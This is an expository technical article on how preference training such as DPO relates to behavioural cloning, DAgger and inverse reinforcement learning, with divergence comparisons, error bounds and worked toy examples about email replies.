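# Expert demonstrations as preferred answers: how preference training relates to behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation

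## Demonstrations, preferences and the quantities used to compare them

In imitation learning, a system learns a behaviour from an expert's examples rather than from a score that a programmer has defined. The method has long been used in robotics, where the examples are recordings of a person steering a vehicle or guiding a robot arm. Developers of language models do much the same when they fine-tune a model on answers that people have written. Preference learning uses comparisons, in which someone reads two answers and picks the better one. The two fields overlap because an expert's answer can serve as the preferred answer in a comparison, with the model's own answer as the rejected one.

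*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses seven training texts from each of twenty authors to teach a language model to write like that author. The texts are emails, blog posts and news articles. A general-purpose model tends to miss a writer's personal style. When Shaikh and colleagues let volunteers correct email drafts by GPT-4, the volunteers often changed nearly half of the text.

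A developer can use the seven emails in three ways. Behavioural cloning trains the model to give those emails high probability. Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation use the emails to learn a score that is high for good emails in this person's manner, and then train the model to write emails that score well. A demonstration-preference method, such as SPIN or DITTO, has the model answer the same requests and trains it to prefer the person's emails to its own.

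A *policy*, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the model treated as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A *demonstration* is a prompt together with the expert's answer to it. The expert is also a policy, $\pi_E$, and the seven emails are samples from it; nobody observes their probabilities. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstrated answer is a polite apology with a new deadline. The preference pair adds a rejected reply that begins "Just say you were busy".

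A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good an answer is. For the emails, it reflects one person's taste. Shaikh and colleagues assume that the expert policy achieves the highest possible average reward. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a policy that the trained model should not move too far from, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

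A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product over its tokens,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Reinforcement learning has a name for step-by-step problems of this kind, the Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the process in this way and adds that the end-of-answer token leads to a final state where nothing more happens. The whole reward arrives with that last token, and every earlier token earns zero.

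Robotics is harder than text generation in that the designer can't say in advance exactly what an action will do. When an arm pushes a cup, for example, the cup may slide or tip. In text generation, each token is added to the end of the existing text, so the developer knows exactly what the next state will be. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given state, so the possible texts form a tree.

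Because the transitions are known and the reward comes only at the end, the whole answer can be treated as a single action, chosen once when the prompt arrives, as *Back to Basics* (2024) explains. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. The drawback, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, is sparse feedback. A single number scores an entire email without showing which sentence earned it.

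There is some evidence against the shortcut. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) compared the bandit setting with a token-level setting that discounts the reward by a factor of 0.95 per step, so that less of it reaches the early tokens. On a film-review task, the two settings produced about equally positive text, but the bandit setting's text was significantly less natural. This result concerns how smoothly a reinforcement learning algorithm trains, and discounting also changes the objective, so it does not show that the whole-answer view is wrong as a description. The view does fail when something outside the model acts partway through, such as a user who replies or a tool that returns a result, because the next state then depends on more than the token the model chose.

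### Four distances between expert and model

Suppose a request to move Thursday's meeting has only three possible answers. A is a two-line note, B is a longer friendly message, and C is a formal letter. The expert writes them with probabilities $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the model with probabilities $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. The model writes B as often as the expert does, but it writes A too rarely and C far too often.

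Four standard quantities measure how far apart the two policies are. In the table, $p$ is the expert, $q$ is the model, $m=(p+q)/2$ is their average, and logarithms are natural. In the last column, $q$ is instead a model that always answers A.

| Quantity | Formula | Model (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | Always A (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$ | 0.498 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$ | 0.585 | 0.511 |
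| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/m_i)+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/m_i)$ | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_i \lvert p_i-q_i\rvert$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. The forward version averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over the expert's answers: $0.6\log 3 = 0.659$ from A, nothing from B, and $0.1\log 0.2=-0.161$ from C. The reverse version averages over the model's answers, so its largest term is $0.5\log 5=0.805$, from the formal letter that the model overuses. (Usage varies, and Zeng and colleagues at one point attach the word "forward" to a divergence with the trained policy in first place.)

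The order matters in practice because the seven emails are samples from the expert. A developer can estimate forward KL from the probability the model assigns to each email, up to a constant that does not depend on the model. Estimating reverse KL requires new answers from the model and the probability that the expert would have given each one, which is unknown.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.693$, even for policies with no answer in common. Some papers leave out the factors of one half, which doubles the value. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. In the example, it is the 0.4 by which the model overuses C. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.499 for the example's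 forward KL. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses this bound to argue that a small forward KL guarantees that no answer loses more than a known amount of probability.

The last column of the table shows why the choice of divergence can change what a model learns. Reverse KL ranks the model that always writes the two-line note as closer to the expert than the original model. Forward KL puts that same model infinitely far from the expert, because the model gives zero probability to some answers that the expert writes. Total variation puts both models at the same distance from the expert.

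A mode is a peak in a distribution, and researchers call forward KL *mode covering* and reverse KL *mode seeking*. Minimising forward KL forces the model to put some probability wherever the expert does, even if it also puts some where the expert does not. Minimising reverse KL penalises answers that the expert would rarely give but lets the model leave out some that the expert does give. Collapsing onto one mode still carries a finite penalty, which is $\log(1/0.6)=0.511$ for the always-A model, so *TMPO* overstates the case when it says that a policy can do this without penalty.

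*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of why covering all of an expert's modes can be dangerous. An expert driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner's policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it can't have two peaks. Under forward KL the best curve is centred between the expert's two choices and the car hits the obstacle, whereas under reverse KL it is centred near one of them and the car gets past. In the paper's experiments on small control problems, the reverse-KL learner picked one of the expert's modes, while the learners that used forward KL or Jensen-Shannon steered between them.

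Ke and colleagues class the Jensen-Shannon divergence as mode covering, while Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, place it among the divergences that are more mode seeking than forward KL. These classifications differ in emphasis but are compatible, because Jensen-Shannon lies between the two extremes and is bounded above, so the penalty for missing a mode is always finite.

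All of this assumes a model that can't match the expert. Each of the four quantities is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, so a policy flexible enough to equal the expert, and trained to the exact optimum, will match the expert whichever quantity it minimises. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that those conditions rarely hold when a small language model learns from a large one. Matching the expert from seven emails is also difficult because so few samples give only a rough estimate of the expert's distribution.

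Labels such as "mode-seeking" also don't predict everything about a training run. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL, caused more forgetting in language models than reinforcement learning, which minimises reverse KL. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so it might be expected to wipe out more of what a model already knew. In a simplified setting with bell curves, that expectation could hold if the starting policy had one peak, but it failed if the policy had several, because reverse KL could move one peak towards the new target and leave the others alone.

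### From preferences to the DPO loss

To learn from preference pairs one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

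In one justification from economics, the judge perceives each reward with random noise added and chooses the option with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the formula above results.

If answers A, B and C have rewards $\log 3$, $0$ and $-\log 5$, the judge prefers A to B with probability 3/4 and A to C with probability 15/16. Adding 2 to all three rewards changes neither probability.

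The model has a known weakness when preferences come from a group of judges. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who each rank three answers consistently but differently. Their pooled votes favour the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each by two to one. No set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. A single letter-writer with consistent preferences is easier to model.

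Once a reward is in hand, the standard way to train a policy on it is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term favours high-reward answers. The second charges the policy for departing from the reference model, at a price $\beta$ that the developer sets. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this objective and first work out which policy maximises it. Writing the KL term as an average of log-ratios turns the objective into

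$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum makes it so:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL has its minimum, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the exact optimum, and maximising a reward with this penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

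On the toy prompt, suppose the reference is the model $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$, $\beta=1$ and the rewards are those above. The exponentials of the rewards are $3$, $1$ and $1/5$. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives $0.6$, $0.3$ and $0.1$, which already sum to one and are the expert's probabilities. They match because each reward is the logarithm of the expert's probability over the reference's. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same construction to make the optimum equal a chosen target. With these rewards and $\beta=2$, the optimum stays nearer the reference, at about $(0.40, 0.34, 0.26)$. With $\beta=0.5$, it overshoots the expert, to about $(0.85, 0.14, 0.01)$.

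For real text the formula is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than $10^{510}$ answers of a hundred tokens each. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

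Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model for a pair of answers to the same prompt. The difference in rewards is

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The normalising constant cancels here because it depends on the prompt but not the answer, and both answers share the prompt. The preference probability can then be written in terms of two policies, with no separate reward.

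The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and chooses its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The scaled log-ratio $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ now does the work of a reward, and its name is the *implicit reward*. The loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the Bradley-Terry loss with this quantity in the reward's place:

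$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy, so dropping $Z(x)$ loses no information that preferences could provide. Among rewards that differ only in this way, the implicit reward is the one for which $Z(x)=1$, as in the toy example.

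Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. For the pair in which A beats C, again with $\beta=1$, the weight starts at one half because the policy equals the reference and both implicit rewards are zero. The weight has fallen to one sixteenth by the time the policy reaches the expert's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

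Once $\pi_\theta$ is substituted for $\pi^*$, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising reward only under certain conditions. For a given pair of answers, the loss depends on the trained policy only through the ratio of their probabilities. On the pair A and C, the policies $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ and $(0.12,0.86,0.02)$ therefore have the same loss, though the second writes B 86% of the time. Zeng and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a minimiser of the DPO loss gives probability to an answer that appears in no comparison and that the reference model never produces. Maximising the penalised reward rules that out, because the KL penalty would be infinite. DPO therefore needs comparisons that cover the answers a model might give.

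The derivation so far treats each answer as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redo it token by token. The value of the starting state, which is the best penalised reward obtainable from the prompt onwards, replaces $\beta\log Z(x)$. It also cancels when both answers begin from the same prompt. The resulting loss is the same, with each log-ratio written as a sum over tokens.

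In the original DPO recipe, both answers come from the reference model, and a person says which is better. When only existing comparisons were available, with no fine-tuned model to match, "Direct Preference Optimization" (2023) first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the source of the data. In the seven emails, however, the preferred answer comes from a person, the rejected one comes from a model, and nobody has compared them. If A beat C fifteen times in sixteen, as the toy rewards predict, the average loss on that pair would be lowest when the model's ratio of A to C equalled the expert's. If A wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the model's ratio grows well beyond the expert's.

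## Behavioural cloning as maximum likelihood on expert answers

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into prediction. Given $n$ demonstrations $(x_i,y_i)$, it picks the policy that makes the expert's answers most likely, by minimising the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t}).$$

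The second form splits each answer into its tokens. The loss contains no reward, no comparison and no answer written by the model. In robotics, $x$ is what the robot observes and $y$ is the action the person took. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the same loss and gives the firmness of a grip on a wet cup as an example of something that is hard to specify but that demonstrations can capture.

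Averaged over the expert's own distribution of answers, the loss on a prompt is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{Ent}(\pi_E)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first term is the expert's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the expert is, and training can't change it. Minimising the loss therefore minimises forward KL from the expert. For the three possible replies about Thursday's meeting, the model's average loss is 1.396, of which 0.898 is the expert's entropy and 0.498 is the forward KL. A perfect copy of the expert would still have a loss of 0.898 and would be no better than the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation in general is not meant to outperform the expert.

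For language models, this procedure is called supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) describes how fine-tuning turns each demonstration into a series of classification problems, where the input is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the label is the expert's next token. Minimising the resulting loss also minimises forward KL divergence, both token by token and over whole answers. Pretraining on internet text is also behavioural cloning, with everyone who wrote the text as the expert.

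Sun also derives a slightly different loss for matching how often the expert and the model reach each combination of preceding text and next token. This loss gives early tokens more weight than late ones, which makes intuitive sense because every later token depends on the early ones.

### Compounding error

The forward KL over whole answers is a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

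Every term in the likelihood conditions on text the expert wrote, but when the trained model writes an email, it continues its own text. A small mistake can take it to a state that no demonstration contains, where it is more likely to make another. This mismatch between training and use is generally called *covariate shift*, and often exposure bias in language modelling.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage it can do. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

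$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to leave the expert's path, and the other from the number of steps a single departure can spoil.

Take a task of 100 steps in which the policy errs 1% of the time at each step. If an error costs one step and the policy then recovers, the expected loss is $100\times0.01=1$ step. If the first error ruins its own step and everything after it, then step $t$ survives only when the first $t$ choices were all correct, and the expected loss is

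$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big)\approx 37\text{ steps}.$$

The quadratic bound gives $100^2\times0.01=100$ steps, which is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 100 steps out of 100. The table adds a policy with a hundredth of the error rate, for which the bound is informative.

| Steps lost out of 100 | 1% error per step | 0.01% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| Each error costs one step | 1 | 0.01 |
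| The first error ruins the rest | 37 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic bound | 100 | 1 |

With the lower error rate, doubling the task to 200 steps raises the loss in the middle row from 0.50 to 2.0, so the loss grows quadratically while errors are rare. The bound can also be exact. A policy that always errs on the first step, and would never err again on the expert's path, has an average error of 1% over 100 steps, but it loses all 100 if the first error is fatal.

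A language model can't delete a token, but it can recover from some mistakes. If it opens an email too stiffly, the email may still end well, but if it gets the date wrong in the first line, it may build on the mistake. The danger is greater for agents, which are models that act over many turns with tools. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix software bugs in up to 80 turns. They converted the runs of a trained model and its expert into numerical vectors and found that the two grew further apart as a run went on. In one run, the trained model spent its first 29 turns failing to find the bug.

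### DAgger and the expert who answers questions

When the learner reaches states the expert never visited, an obvious remedy is to ask the expert what to do there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turns this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger first trains a policy to clone the expert's demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and repeats. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with useless states.

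The guarantee depends on how well the expert could repair a mistake. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, DAgger produces at least one policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. This bound grows linearly with $T$ when mistakes are easy to repair, since $u$ is then small, but it becomes quadratic again when even the expert cannot recover from a mistake and $u$ is as large as $T$.

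A fixed set of demonstrations can't support this, since it has no labels for states the expert never reached. For the emails, the author would have to read the model's half-finished drafts and supply the next word at each point. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for a kart-racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

The expert is easier to query when it is a stronger language model. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix bugs by learning from a teacher model with 30 billion parameters. On each turn, either the small model or the teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher was chosen less often as training went on. The teacher labelled every turn, whichever model acted. They tested the small models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

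| Issues resolved | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behavioural cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger-style training | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Cloning alone produced most of the improvement, and DAgger added 4 to 6 points. Li and colleagues also measured the smaller model's divergence from its teacher in the states the smaller model reached. Under cloning, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The rise under cloning is expected from covariate shift, because a model can keep improving in the teacher's states while getting worse in its own.

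Lauffer and colleagues used a looser version of DAgger in which the trained model starts the task, the expert takes over after a random number of turns and finishes it, and training uses only the expert's part of successful runs. This loses DAgger's formal guarantee but allows each finished run to be checked with software tests. The relative improvement over ordinary cloning was 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

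### A guarantee that need not worsen with length

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do much better under four assumptions. The learner must use the log-loss given above. The set of policies it chooses from, $\Pi$, must contain the expert (*realisability*). The total reward of a run must lie between 0 and some number $R$. The size of $\Pi$ must not grow with the length of the task, which is reasonable if the same parameters produce every step, as they do in a language model.

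The proof starts from the fact that log-loss cloning is maximum likelihood over whole runs, or trajectories. The probability of a trajectory includes the environment's transitions, but these are the same for every policy and so don't affect the choice. Standard results then bound the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's trajectories and the expert's, $D^2=\sum_i(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i})^2$. (For the three email replies, it is 0.26.) With probability at least $1-\delta$,

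$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. The number of steps does not appear.

What remains is to turn this distance into lost reward. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. Until the first step at which the clone and the expert choose differently, they have followed the same path. The chance that they ever differ is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is acting, and moving from the expert's states to the clone's costs nothing. The loss is at most $R$ times that chance. With $J$ now standing for reward instead of cost, the result is

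$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the reward is a single score for the finished answer, $R$ is fixed and the bound does not depend on length. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$.

People are not deterministic, and the author of the seven emails might word the same message differently on another day. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the order of

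$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{R\log n\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices change the expected reward, and is at most $R^2$. With one score per answer, the bound still does not depend on length, but it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations. If every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $T^2$ if a single action can change the outcome a lot.

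These bounds describe how the loss scales, but they are too weak to predict how well a real model will do. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the deterministic bound is about $140R/n$, so it takes 14,000 demonstrations to bring it down to 1% of the reward range. With the seven emails in the example, it is vacuous, as the quadratic bound was.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, no method can improve on these rates for every set of policies, even if it can question the expert. DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but its second is simple and repairs any mistake in the first. DAgger needs to learn only the second action, whereas cloning has to learn both.

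Foster and colleagues trained clones with the same network design as the expert, which makes realisability hold. They varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps in two experiments, one with a simulated walking figure and one with the Atari game Beamrider. With rewards rescaled so that the expert always scored about 1, the clone's shortfall did not grow with length on the walking task and shrank slightly on Beamrider. It grew a little on a driving task.

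The shortfall grew clearly on the one language task, in which a small transformer had to close open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert, so the set of policies must also grow. The expert network's weights grew with length, which fits this explanation, but they are an indirect measure of complexity. The support for length-independence therefore comes mainly from control tasks in which the expert stays the same.

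### Why the two bounds are compatible

The two results differ in what they hold fixed. Ross and Bagnell's bound applies to any policy with a given error rate, however it was trained, and the error rate stays the same as the task gets longer. A policy with a 1% error rate per step has a 63% chance of departing from the expert at least once in 100 steps, and is almost certain to do so in 1,000. The newer theorem does not guarantee that such a policy will do well.

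Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations and ask what error rate cloning will reach. Suppose there are enough demonstrations to keep the chance of any departure from the expert during a task at 10%. If errors are equally likely at every step, the error rate is about 0.1% per step for a 100-step task and about 0.01% for a 1,000-step task. The quadratic bound is then 10.5 lost steps for the 100-step task and 105 for the 1,000-step task. The bound grows only in proportion to the length because the error rate falls as the task gets longer. The rate can fall because a longer demonstration contains more steps, and the same parameters learn from all of them.

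This advantage disappears if each step has its own policy. The number of possible policies then grows with task length, and the quadratic dependence on length returns for tasks that give a reward at every step. DAgger has a provable advantage in that setting, which is where earlier theoretical work had found one.

### What remains against cloning

Realisability is the assumption most likely to fail. A small model may be unable to represent a much larger expert model, or the expert may have information that the model lacks. For instance, someone who writes an email to reschedule Thursday's meeting has looked at a calendar, and a model given only the request can't reproduce their choice of a new time.

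Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that in this case, cloning with the log-loss can pick a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is of the order of $\varepsilon^2T$, even if another policy in the set is within $\varepsilon^2$. More data does not help, because the wrong policy can have the lower log-loss even with unlimited data. The log-loss heavily penalises a policy that gives almost no probability to something the expert does. If the best available policy also avoids this, so that it is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure, the guarantee that does not depend on length still holds.

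Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better loss could avoid the problem. They proved that any method that adds up separate losses for each token can have an error larger than the best available policy's by a factor proportional to $T$. In their example, however, the best policy's error is only $2^{-T}$, so the multiplied error is still tiny, and they leave a stronger example as an open problem. A different method, the $\rho$-estimator, keeps the error within a constant factor of the best possible. It compares each candidate policy on whole answers with the alternative that does best against it, which is impractical to compute for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for a simple class of sequence models no efficient algorithm can come close to that performance in every case.

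Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) give some support for this. In tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, cloning got considerably worse as tasks grew longer, and DAgger less so. The paper contrasts this with the experiments by Foster and colleagues, in which the learner could represent the expert, and suggests that misspecification may matter more than a shortage of data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes a further difficulty in continuous control. A good fit to the expert's runs shows only that the clone matches the expert close to those runs, so some dependence on task length may be unavoidable.

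Imperfect optimisation causes a related problem. Foster and colleagues show that if training stops short of the lowest possible log-loss, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the shortfall. But the shortfall is summed over all the tokens in an answer, so a model that is slightly worse than it could be on every token falls further short on a long answer than on a short one. Foster and colleagues suspect that the compounding errors seen in language models come from difficulties with optimisation, architecture or data, rather than from next-token prediction itself.

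With few demonstrations, the training loss also becomes a poor measure of how well the model imitates the expert. Its link to forward KL holds when the loss is averaged over everything the expert might write. With seven emails, each answering a different request, a model can bring its training loss to zero by reproducing each email word for word, so the loss doesn't show how the model would answer an eighth request.

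Cloning also never uses the model's own answers. Suppose the model that writes A, B and C with probabilities $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ is trained on one demonstration, in which the expert wrote A. The training step raises A's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers B's and C's in proportion to 0.3 and 0.5, the probabilities the model already gave them. B is a good answer that the expert writes 30% of the time, while C is the formal letter that the model overuses. A single demonstration of A can't distinguish them. Over many demonstrations, the changes to B's score cancel out, but those to C's do not, because the expert sometimes writes B and rarely writes C. Half of the model's own answers would be C, but cloning doesn't sample those answers during training.

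## Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind an expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal. There are many, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. They suggested picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones.

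A further difficulty arises with the three replies about Thursday's meeting, where the expert writes A, B and C with probabilities $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$. Someone who always maximised reward would write all three only if they were equally good, so the only reward that fits gives them equal value. Equal rewards can't explain why the expert writes the two-line note six times as often as the formal letter.

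### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Ziebart and colleagues described taxi routes by features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner whose average features match the driver's earns as much reward as the driver, whatever the weights are. Many distributions over routes achieve this match. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. In this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

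With a reference model and a price $\beta$ for leaving it, the same idea gives the policy from the derivation of DPO, $\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. The learner looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely under this policy, an objective that Zeng and colleagues also use for language models:

$$L(r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\Big[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]-\log Z(x).$$

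Differentiating $\log Z(x)$ gives an average over the policy's own answers, so the gradient with respect to the reward's parameters is

$$\nabla L=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

Each step raises the reward of what the expert does and lowers the reward of what the policy does. On the toy prompt with $\beta=1$, each answer has its own adjustable reward, which starts at zero. The policy then equals the reference, $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$, and the gradient is $0.6-0.2=0.4$ for A, zero for B and $0.1-0.5=-0.4$ for C. After a step of size one, the policy is about $(0.32,0.32,0.36)$. The gradient reaches zero when the policy matches the expert, at rewards of $\log3$, $0$ and $-\log5$ plus a constant.

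Cloning would reach the same policy here, because it maximises the same likelihood and rewards chosen freely for each answer can produce any policy. The two methods produce different policies when the reward has a simpler form than the policy, as it does when it depends on a few road features. Cloning can also calculate the likelihood of a demonstration exactly, because a language model's next-token probabilities sum to one. With a reward for whole answers, the likelihood contains the unknown normalising constant $Z(x)$, so the learner has to sample its own answers to estimate the second half of the gradient.

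Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. For 7,403 unseen trips, the model was given the start and end, and its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. Choosing the fastest route gave 72.4%, and an earlier method that learned a reward gave 75.3%.

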